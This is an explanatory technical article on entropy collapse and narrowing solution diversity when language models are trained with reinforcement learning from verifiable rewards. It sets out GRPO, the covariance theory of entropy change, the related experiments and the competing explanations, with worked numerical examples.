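# Entropy collapse and lost output diversity in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

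## How the training works and what is seen to narrow

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and an update to the model's weights makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Developers apply it mostly to mathematics and programming, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. RLVR usually raises the share of attempts that succeed, but it also tends to make the attempts more alike. The best-known symptom is entropy collapse, in which the model's choice of each next word becomes nearly deterministic, often early in training. Many groups have reported it, but they disagree about the cause.

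### One round of training

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the policy also determines the probability of every complete response.

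The reward comes from a verifier, which *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines as a deterministic function that returns 1 when the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. For code, a program is correct when it passes its unit tests. In the basic version, nothing else about the response affects the score. An algebraic solution and a geometric one that reach the correct answer both earn 1, and so does a muddled derivation that reaches it by luck. Training maximises the expected reward, which for a 0-or-1 reward is the probability of a correct response.

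Most experiments on entropy collapse use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. That model's rewards came from a second neural network, which RLVR replaces with the verifier.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples a group of $G$ complete responses, or rollouts, for each. The DeepSeekMath run used 64 rollouts per question. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used 16, with 256 prompts in a batch.
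2. The verifier scores every rollout, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for each prompt.
3. The trainer converts each reward into an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$, which measures how much better a rollout did than the rest of its group.
4. A gradient step raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others.

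If two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens that didn't affect whether it succeeded. When all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

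### The clipped objective

The quantity that GRPO maximises in the fourth step is

$$
\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}J_i\Big],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\big(m_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big),
$$

$$
m_{i,t}=\min\big(\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i,\ \rho_{i,t}A_i\big),
$$

$$
\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}.
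$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, $J_i$ is its contribution to the objective, $m_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for its $t$-th token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that generated the rollouts.

The **importance ratio** $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. A token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12 has a ratio of 1.2. The ratio starts at 1 and changes only when the trainer takes several gradient steps on the same batch. In the usual arrangement, described by Jin and colleagues, the trainer splits a batch into mini-batches and updates once on each. The first update is on-policy because the current model generated the rollouts, but later updates are off-policy because the model has changed since then.

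The **clip** limits how far those repeated steps can move a token's probability. For a token with positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, so the token's gradient becomes zero. For a token with negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio drops below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. With both limits at the common default of 0.2, a token sampled at probability 0.10 gets no further push upward past 0.12 or downward past 0.08. Because the formula takes a minimum, the clip does not block moves back toward the sampled probability, so a positive-advantage token that has fallen to 0.07 can still rise. The original algorithm had a single $\varepsilon$. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system, split it in two to give rare tokens more room to rise, a setting known as asymmetric clipping. If the trainer takes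 only one step per batch, as in the DeepSeekMath run, the ratio is always 1 and the clip has no effect.

The **KL penalty** $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$ is an optional term that penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath estimated $D_{\text{KL}}$ at each token as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04, while Jin and colleagues removed the term.

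The **sampling temperature** $T$ does not appear in the formula, but it affects the rollouts used in it. The sampler divides the model's raw scores by $T$ before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the tokens that were already most likely. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 move to roughly 0.91 and 0.09 at a temperature of 0.6. Jin and colleagues both trained and tested at 1.0. Yue and colleagues trained their own models at 1.0 but ran their main tests at 0.6, so the two groups' figures are hard to compare directly.

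### What researchers measure

**Token entropy** is the number most training systems log. For a context $s$, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$
\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta \mid s) = -\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),
$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, and then average it over the positions of each response and over the responses in a batch.

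If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is $-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.056$. If two tokens are equally likely, it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is about 1.06 in the first case and exactly 2 in the second. If nine out of ten positions in a response are like the first case and the tenth is like the second, the average entropy per position is about 0.12.

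This average differs from the entropy of the complete response, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) points out. If the first token of a 500-token solution is an even choice between two methods and everything after it is determined, the model uses each method half the time, but its average token entropy is only 0.0014. A model that has only one method but chooses evenly between "so" and "thus" at fifty places in a solution of the same length has an average token entropy fifty times higher.

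**Mean@k** is the average accuracy of $k$ sampled responses, and **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of $k$ is correct. Consider two models on two problems. One solves each problem half the time; the other always solves the first and never the second. Both have a mean@k of 50%. At $k=8$ the first model has a pass@k of 99.6% and the second is still at 50%. To estimate pass@k without much noise, Yue and colleagues draw $n \ge k$ responses per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average

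$$
1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}
$$

over the problems. With 16 responses of which 2 are correct, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.77, and that of pass@1 is 0.125.

Pass@k is often read as a measure of diversity, but it counts problems rather than methods. A model that solves every problem in one rigid way has a perfect score. **Solution diversity** is how widely the correct responses to one problem spread over distinct methods. Yu and colleagues make it precise by sorting responses that have both a correct answer and valid reasoning into groups $z$ that share a core strategy, and computing an effective number of strategies,

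$$
N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{z} q(z)\log q(z)\Big),
$$

where $q(z)$ is the share of those responses that use strategy $z$. Four strategies in equal use give 4. If one strategy takes 97% and three others take 1% each, the effective number is 1.18, although none of the four has vanished. The hard part is the sorting, which needs a judge of what counts as the same method. Cheaper proxies count repeated word sequences. Jin and colleagues found that one such count rose and fell with token entropy during training (an average rank correlation of 0.88), but this is evidence about wording, and two solutions can share a method without sharing a sentence.

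### The observation

Token entropy falls early in training, single-attempt accuracy rises, and pass@k at large $k$ often ends below that of the starting model. *DAPO* reports that entropy falls quickly under ordinary GRPO and that the responses in some groups become nearly identical. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adds that this loss of diversity can eventually stall learning, which is consistent with how advantages are calculated, since identical rollouts receive identical rewards and therefore have zero advantage. Jin and colleagues report that the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, was about 0.37 before training, 0.12 after training with one update per batch, and 0.018 with four. Yue and colleagues tracked accuracy and coverage in a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, through 450 steps of GRPO on 2,000 competition-style problems, with another 821 held out.

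| Qwen2.5-7B under GRPO | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The gain in pass@1 is far larger than the loss in pass@256. Still, the trained model solves about 43 fewer of the held-out problems within 256 tries than the starting model did. Between steps 300 and 450, held-out pass@1 rose by 1.2 points while pass@256 fell by 2.7 points.

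Coverage falls less consistently than entropy. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the same model's pass@256 rose from 96.2 to 97.2, then fell to 95.4. In the run by Jin and colleagues whose entropy fell to 0.018, average pass@64 rose from 68.4 to 71.3 on five mathematics benchmarks, but fell from 55.3 to 52.5 on coding and instruction-following, which the training data did not cover. So entropy can collapse without a matching fall in pass@k, at least at moderate $k$. Where coverage does fall, lower entropy does not fully explain the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, it still solved fewer problems than the starting model at large $k$.

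Yu and colleagues give a reason to expect such mismatches. A fall in entropy can mean that the model has stopped making certain errors, that it has settled on standard wording for the same method, or that it has dropped correct methods it used to find. Only the last reduces solution diversity.

### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed three main kinds of cause. The first is the reward itself. Correct responses tend to be those the model already makes likely, so rewarding correctness concentrates probability on them further. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) summarises this as a positive correlation between reward and rollout probability. The second is on-policy sampling. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that it leads training to favour one of several equally rewarded answers, because whichever answer appears more often in a group receives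 more of the update. The third is the training settings, above all the clip, which Park and colleagues argue pushes entropy up or down even when the reward carries no information.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several other explanations proposed in the past year, including premature confidence at a small number of decision points in a solution. The three explanations above are compatible, since the reward, chance in sampling and clipping can all affect a single gradient step. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes and under which settings.

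Training may concentrate a model's responses on one habit even when the reward doesn't favour it, which matters to anyone who explains a model's behaviour from its samples. Suppose a developer rewards a model for correct answers, with a small bonus for tidy formatting. A researcher then draws 100 responses, and all of them end by substituting the answer back into the original equation. Perhaps the starting model did this in 30 responses out of 100, and training concentrated on it although neither reward term favoured it over other endings. The researcher would then be wrong to conclude that one of the terms taught the habit, and a second run with the same rewards and a different random seed might have settled on another ending.

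## The case that the reward causes the narrowing

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the most developed version of the reward explanation. They describe training as trading entropy for reward. If the model is usually right where it is confident, an accurate verifier and an ordinary gradient step are enough to reduce entropy.

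They first trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, on mathematics and code. By default, they used no KL penalty and set both clip limits to 0.2. Over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. Both figures were above 93% by step 800, a third of the way through. To explain the fall in entropy, they derive how a single update changes it.

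### How one update changes entropy

Fix a context and write $\pi(a)$ for the probability of token $a$ there. The model computes a raw score $z_a$ for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$
\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.
$$

Differentiating this gives the effect of one token's logit on every probability:

$$
\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial z_b}=\pi(a)\big(\mathbf{1}\{a=b\}-\pi(b)\big).
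$$

Raising the logit of $b$ therefore raises the probability of $b$ and takes from the other tokens in proportion to what they have. The derivative of the token entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is then

$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial z_b}=-\sum_a \frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial z_b}\big(\log\pi(a)+1\big)=-\pi(b)\big(\log\pi(b)+\mathcal{H}\big).
$$

The 1 drops out because the probabilities always sum to one. An update changes every logit a little, by $\Delta z_b$, and to first order the effects add up:

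$$
\Delta\mathcal{H}\approx-\sum_b \pi(b)\big(\log\pi(b)+\mathcal{H}\big)\Delta z_b=-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big).
$$

The average of $\log\pi(a)$ is $-\mathcal{H}$, so the bracket is a token's log-probability minus the average, which makes the sum a covariance. Entropy falls when the logits that rise most belong to tokens that were already likely.

So far the result holds whatever moved the logits. The reward comes in through the training rule. Let $A(a)$ be the expected reward after choosing $a$, minus the average expected reward at this context. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $z_a$ is $\pi(a)A(a)$, so a plain policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$. A natural policy gradient, which rescales the step according to how strongly each parameter affects the distribution, changes it by $\eta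 A(a)$. Substituting each into the covariance gives

$$
\Delta\mathcal{H}\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\pi(a)A(a)\big)\quad\text{(plain)},
$$

$$
\Delta\mathcal{H}\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big)\quad\text{(natural)}.
$$

Cui and colleagues adapt the argument from an earlier derivation by Jiacai Liu. Developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it requires a lot of computation, but the second formula is simpler, and Cui and colleagues use it to identify the tokens they think cause collapse.

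### An example with three tokens

Suppose a context allows three tokens. In one case, only the most likely token leads to a correct answer, and in the other, only the least likely token does.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Log-probability | −0.357 | −1.609 | −2.303 |
| Advantage if only A is correct | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Advantage if only C is correct | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

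The entropy is 0.802. Because the advantages average to zero, the covariance is the sum of probability × advantage × log-probability. If A is correct, this is

$$
0.7(0.3)(-0.357)+0.2(-0.7)(-1.609)+0.1(-0.7)(-2.303)\approx 0.312.
$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the natural-gradient formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.0312. Computing the new probabilities exactly (0.721, 0.186 and 0.093) gives a fall of 0.0315.

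If C is correct, the covariance is

$$
0.7(-0.1)(-0.357)+0.2(-0.1)(-1.609)+0.1(0.9)(-2.303)\approx-0.150,
$$

so the formula predicts a rise of 0.0150, and the exact rise is 0.0151. The plain gradient produces covariances with the same signs, 0.099 and −0.032. It multiplies each push by the token's own probability, so a rare correct token gains ground more slowly.

In the second case, entropy rises only temporarily. C's probability keeps increasing as training continues, and entropy peaks when it reaches about 0.37. After that, the covariance is positive and entropy falls towards zero. This strongly supports the reward explanation, because when only one choice earns the reward, maximising the reward means making that choice every time, however unlikely it was at the start.

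### Why the covariance is usually positive

The sign of the covariance depends on whether likely answers tend to be correct, and several measurements suggest that they do. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses before training. Both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generally gave higher probability to the correct ones. Yu and colleagues found a related pattern after training, with failed responses having higher token entropy than successful ones at all 12 endpoints they compared. Because harder problems could have explained the difference, they repeated the comparison on questions with enough samples of both kinds, and the confidence interval still excluded equal entropy at 10 of the 12 endpoints.

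Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with on-policy GRPO. They treated each whole response as one action, computed the covariance within each prompt's group, and averaged over the batch. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy was falling fastest, then settled at a lower positive value. It was also higher on prompts the model often solved than on hard ones, where a response's high probability is a less reliable sign that it is correct.

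*No Free Lunch* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the reward for a response is the model's own average log-probability. More likely responses then get higher rewards by definition, and every update lowers entropy. A correctness reward resembles this one to the extent that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

The average covariance can be small because large positive and negative values cancel. At the first training step, Cui and colleagues scored each sampled token by multiplying its log-probability's deviation from the batch mean by its advantage's deviation. The mean score was 0.003 over all tokens, but 0.152 in the top half and 3.112 in the top 0.2%. The bottom half must then have averaged about −0.146, nearly cancelling the top half. The top 0.2% alone contributed 0.006 to the mean, twice the total. Cui and colleagues conclude that a few outlying tokens trigger the collapse.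 However, these scores compare tokens across different contexts, while the derivation compares alternatives within one context, so a token can score highly simply because its context was easy.

### Checks against measured entropy

Cui and colleagues support the theory by plotting the covariance alongside the drop in entropy at each step. The two curves have similar shapes, but both start high and decay, as many quantities do during training, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the theory.

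Jin and colleagues applied a harder test. They reran training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, recorded both versions of the covariance, and computed the rank correlation between each version and the fall in entropy from step to step. A high correlation would mean that entropy fell most at the steps with the largest covariance. They tested five settings: GRPO with one update per batch, GRPO with four, two runs that used only some of the tokens, and one that reweighted the tokens. Both quantities fluctuated throughout, and the correlations were generally small in every setting.

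Jin and colleagues suggest that the optimizer is responsible. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which a logit moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers typically train language models with AdamW, which sets each step using running averages of each weight's gradient and its square. The change in a logit then depends on earlier batches as well as the current advantages. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not rerun the test with plain gradient descent. Noise is another possible cause. If each step's entropy comes from a fresh batch of prompts, the difference between two steps partly reflects the change of prompts.

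Yu and colleagues also tested the covariance formula, but used the actual logit changes between saved checkpoints instead of inferring them from advantages. Across 44 pairs of checkpoints from 11 runs, the formula gave the right sign for the change in entropy in 42, with a rank correlation of 0.986 and a median error of 12.7%. So the step from logits to entropy works well on real models, but it is calculus and would work equally well if something other than the reward had moved the logits. The reward explanation also needs the step from advantages to logits, and Jin and colleagues' weak correlations suggest that the explanation fails at this step.

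Besides the optimizer, there is a structural reason to expect trouble at that step. The derivation gives each context its own free logits, a condition that *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) states explicitly. In a neural network, all contexts share the same weights, so an update meant for one response also changes others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) writes the rate at which response $y_i$ gains log-probability as

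$$
\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_i\mid x)=\eta\sum_{j}A_j\,\langle g_i,g_j\rangle,
$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of that response's log-probability, and the inner product $\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$ measures how far a push on response $j$ carries over to response $i$. A correct response can lose probability if it resembles enough failed ones. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) calls the exact change in entropy intractable for large models and uses the first-order formula only as a diagnostic.

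Random rewards are another problem for the formula. They make the average covariance zero, but Park and colleagues find that entropy can still change.

### Tokens with positive advantage

Jin and colleagues claim more specifically that tokens with positive advantage are the main drivers of collapse. When a sampled token has positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers the probability of the alternatives. They argue that these updates mostly make likely tokens more likely, because likely tokens are sampled most often. A negative advantage lowers the sampled token's probability and raises the probability of the alternatives, which should spread probability out again.

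To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch, computing the loss in one run only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and in another only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. The model's entropy before training was about 0.37. The accuracy columns show averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens used in training | Entropy after training | Mean@64 | Pass@64 |
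|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

The two partial runs differ greatly in entropy but have nearly the same mean@64. Jin and colleagues based a remedy on this result, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which changes the weight of positive-advantage tokens during training.

The experiment shows that the choice of tokens matters, but the covariance formula does not explain why. In the earlier example, only token A is correct. If every correct sample has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, a plain gradient step changes the three logits by the following amounts, in units of $\eta$.

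| Sampled token | Chance | Advantage | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | +1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | −1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |

Weighted by its probability, the successful sample contributes (0.21, −0.14, −0.07). The two failures contribute 0.2 × (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), which is also (0.21, −0.14, −0.07). On average, training on successes alone pushes the model in the same direction as training on failures alone, and here both lower entropy. GRPO's actual advantages would change the sizes of the two pushes but not their direction. The argument from likely tokens does not show this because it leaves out the rarer samples, each of which moves the likely token further.

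The gap between 0.015 and 0.884 must therefore come from something the average over a single small step leaves out, such as sampling noise, the later off-policy updates or the clip. The clip is a plausible candidate because its upper limit acts only on positive advantages and its lower limit only on negative ones, so each partial run removed one of the limits along with some of the tokens. Park and colleagues argue that the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it, which matches the direction of both results. Repeating the experiment with one update per batch, where the clip has no effect, would separate the two explanations.

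Results on the second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also complicate the claim. When Jin and colleagues trained it only on tokens with zero or negative advantage, they expected the probabilities of its responses to fall, but the average probability rose for both correct and incorrect responses.

### The trade between entropy and accuracy

The other half of the reward explanation is an empirical curve. Cui and colleagues found that they could describe the relation between benchmark accuracy $R$ and token entropy $\mathcal{H}$ during a run with two constants:

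$$
R=-a\,e^{\mathcal{H}}+b.
$$

The curve is a straight line when plotted against $e^{\mathcal{H}}$, an effective number of options per token, and accuracy rises by $a$ for each option lost. The number of options cannot go below one, so accuracy cannot rise above $b-a$, its value at zero entropy. With invented constants $a=0.2$ and $b=0.65$, accuracy would be 28.6% at an entropy of 0.6 and 42.9% at 0.1, with a ceiling of 45%. A model at 0.1 could gain only about two more points, however long training continued.

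The curve fitted more than 200 data points and held for both mathematics and code. For the Qwen2.5 models, constants estimated from the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve under GRPO and two other algorithms, RLOO and PRIME, which estimate advantages differently. The constants changed with the training data and varied smoothly with model size. Cui and colleagues infer that the constants reflect the model and its data rather than the algorithm. They attribute the ceiling to the exhaustion of entropy, not to an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

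Such regularity is useful for planning a run, but it does not show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Within a run, entropy falls quickly and accuracy rises quickly before both level off, so a smooth curve with two free constants can easily fit the relationship between them. Learning to avoid errors could produce both changes. A causal test has to keep entropy high and check whether accuracy still improves.

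Jin and colleagues did this by adding an entropy bonus that switches on whenever entropy drops below a threshold. With the threshold at the starting model's level, entropy ended at 0.31, about 17 times higher than under ordinary GRPO. Mean@64 on the mathematics benchmarks was 45.4 with the bonus and 45.0 without. If the model had to give up entropy to gain accuracy, the run with the bonus should have scored far lower. It did so on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark outside the training domain, where mean@64 was 6.3 with the bonus and 12.4 without. A general trade-off between entropy and accuracy would make the rank correlation between entropy and mean@64 negative on every benchmark, but it ranged from −0.89 on LiveCodeBench to +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of instruction-following.

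Comparisons between algorithms are also mixed. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six objectives, including GTPO and two remedies by Cui and colleagues, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrain updates on high-covariance tokens. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy, and its final entropy was among the lowest. But GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training at both sizes and did not have the best accuracy at either. It averaged 24.0% at 3 billion parameters, compared with 27.8% for Clip-Cov, and 31.4% at 7 billion, where KL-Cov was best with 35.7%. The rankings are uncertain because each run used one random seed, but they give no consistent sign that lower entropy leads to higher accuracy.

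Cui and colleagues similarly limit their claim. They present the curve as a description of runs without entropy control, note that researchers using other models or off-policy data saw different patterns, and report no relationship between entropy and performance once they intervened on entropy. A developer who controls entropy during training therefore can't assume that the predicted ceiling holds.

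## The case that on-policy updates pick a winner among correct answers

Training moves probability from wrong answers to right ones because right answers earn more reward. But two correct answers to the same problem both earn a reward of 1, so the reward does not explain why a model that already finds both should drop one. Lochab and colleagues argue that the training procedure, rather than the reward, determines which correct answer the model keeps.

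### What the reward leaves open

Fix a prompt and write $p_y$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$. In this argument, an answer stands for a cluster of responses that share a reasoning strategy. The expected reward is then a sum over the correct answers:

$$
J=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}p_y .
$$

By the indifference theorem of Lochab and colleagues, every policy with all its probability on correct answers is optimal, because $J$ cannot exceed 1 and equals 1 whenever the wrong answers have probability zero. If a problem has four correct answers, a policy that always gives the same one scores 1, and so does a policy that gives each of them a quarter of the time. The gradient is zero for both policies, so it does not move training from one to the other.

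Moving probability from one correct answer to another leaves $J$ unchanged even before the model is fully accurate. In the earlier three-token example, only one token led to a correct answer, so maximising the reward forced the model to concentrate on it. When several answers are correct, the model can maximise the reward without concentrating on one of them, so something else must explain why it does.

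### How a small lead grows

Lochab and colleagues describe a four-step cycle. Suppose correct answer A has probability 0.5, correct answer B has probability 0.1, and wrong answers share the other 0.4. The trainer draws $K=8$ rollouts.

1. **Unequal counts.** The number of times an answer appears, $N_y$, follows a binomial distribution with mean $Kp_y$. On average, A appears 4 times and B appears 0.8 times.
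2. **Larger updates for frequent answers.** Every correct rollout in a group has the same advantage, $A^+$, so the total push on an answer grows with its count. For a softmax policy with one logit per answer, the logit of a correct answer rises by $\eta A^+N_y$. If A appears four times, B once and wrong answers three times, $A^+$ is 0.77, and the two logits rise by $3.10\eta$ and $0.77\eta$.
3. **Widening ratios.** The logarithm of $p_A/p_B$ is the difference between the two logits, so it increases when A's logit rises more.
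4. **Loss of rare answers.** An answer that never appears in the group gets no push of its own. The chance that it appears at least once is $1-(1-p_y)^K$, which is 0.57 for B. If B's probability drops to 0.01, the chance is 0.08.

The counts vary from batch to batch, but the average direction does not depend on luck. The exact gradient of $J$ changes the logit of a correct answer by $\eta p_y(1-J)$, so the log-ratio changes by

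$$
\Delta\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\eta\,(0.5-0.1)(1-0.6)=0.16\,\eta .
$$

Lochab and colleagues conclude that this drift accelerates, because the gap between the probabilities widens as A becomes more likely. But their formula treats $A^+$ as constant. In the exact gradient, the factor $1-J$ shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. GRPO's normalised advantage shrinks too, and $A^+$ is only about 0.1 at 99% accuracy. The drift therefore slows once the model solves the problem reliably.

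A widening ratio also doesn't guarantee that B becomes rarer, because both correct answers can gain probability from wrong ones. If a single wrong answer holds the remaining 0.4, the first update raises B's log-probability by about $0.03\eta$. If forty wrong answers hold 0.01 each, the update lowers B's log-probability by about $0.06\eta$. In the second case, each wrong answer is too rare for the update to take much probability from it, and some of A's gain comes from B.

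Lochab and colleagues call the loss of rare answers irreversible. In a model with separate logits for each prompt, an answer with probability 0.01 would go a long time without being reinforced. But their language-model runs made two passes over 10,000 problems with 8 rollouts per problem, so each problem received only two rounds of updates, too few for the cycle to finish on a single problem. If the cycle explains the narrowing of language models, it must work through tendencies that apply across many problems, such as a preference for algebra over geometry. Shared weights make this plausible, but they also allow a method's probability to recover on one problem because the method succeeded on another. The four-step derivation doesn't account for either effect.

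### Whether to blame the objective or the update rule

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the objective itself. They consider a softmax policy that chooses directly among final outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in continuous time. This setting removes sampling noise and any difficulty in finding good outcomes. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ with rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, they show that

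$$
\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,\qquad a_i=r_i-J .
$$

For answers A and B, this gives the same 0.16 as before. The advantages are equal, so the whole difference comes from the factors $p_i$ and $p_j$. Sinha and colleagues trace these factors to the definition of expected reward, which multiplies each outcome's reward by its probability. They conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective, regardless of the exploration strategy or optimization algorithm.

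The claim about the optimization algorithm does not follow from the theorem, which assumes an ordinary gradient. A short derivation shows what happens with a natural gradient, though neither Lochab and colleagues nor Sinha and colleagues report this comparison. A natural-gradient step changes each logit by $\eta a_i$, without the factor $p_i$. The log-ratio then changes by

$$
\Delta\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=\eta(a_i-a_j)=\eta(r_i-r_j),
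$$

which is zero for two equally rewarded answers. The result also holds on average when the trainer estimates the step from rollouts. A sampled natural-gradient step divides each answer's count by $Kp_y$, and since the expected count is proportional to $p_y$, frequent answers have no advantage. The objective is the same in both cases, so the drift between equally rewarded answers belongs to the update rule.

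According to the paper's abstract, the log-ratio evolves linearly in the difference between the two rewards. That describes the natural gradient, under which answers with equal rewards keep their relative shares, but it does not match the paper's own theorem.

The equations also give the size of the drift over a whole run. Suppose a single wrong answer has the initial 0.4 probability. A starts with 83% of the correct responses. Under the ordinary gradient, its share rises to 97% by the time accuracy reaches 99%, and to 99% when accuracy reaches 99.9%. Under a natural gradient, its share stays at 83%. So the ordinary gradient concentrates the model on A, but the shrinking advantage makes this slower than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe.

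The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the fraction of rollouts in the group that have the same outcome. If both A and B earn a reward of 1, and four of eight rollouts give A while one gives B, each A rollout's reward becomes 2 and the B rollout's becomes 8, so the two answers receive the same total.

| Update rule | Initial change in $\log(p_A/p_B)$ | A's share of correct responses during training |
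|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | $+0.16\eta$ | Rises from 83% to 97% at 99% accuracy |
| Natural gradient | 0 | Stays at 83% |
| Inverse probability scaling | $-0.8\eta$ | Falls towards 50% |

Sinha and colleagues present the scaling as a correction to the objective. Taken literally, the new objective is $\sum_o p_o\,(r_o/p_o)=\sum_o r_o$, which has the same value for every policy that gives each outcome some probability. The scaling works because the trainer treats the $p_o$ in the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. The resulting step is the gradient of a different objective, $\sum_o r_o\log p_o$, which is highest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. A developer can therefore remove the drift by changing the update rule, or add a pull towards even use of correct answers by changing the objective. Lochab and colleagues change the objective,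 adding a penalty on uneven use. They attribute the problem jointly to the sampling dynamics and to an objective that has the same value however probability is divided among correct answers.

Experiments with inverse probability scaling suggest that frequency weighting also matters in language models. Sinha and colleagues used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has several valid hypotheses, all of them known. They measured the share of valid hypotheses that a trained model produced, averaged over five random seeds. Adding the scaling to ordinary GRPO raised this share from 16.0% to 43.9% on causal inference, from 31.6% to 90.0% on reconstructing three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 60.7% on a task about Boolean rules. Both versions used a KL penalty and the same underlying reward.

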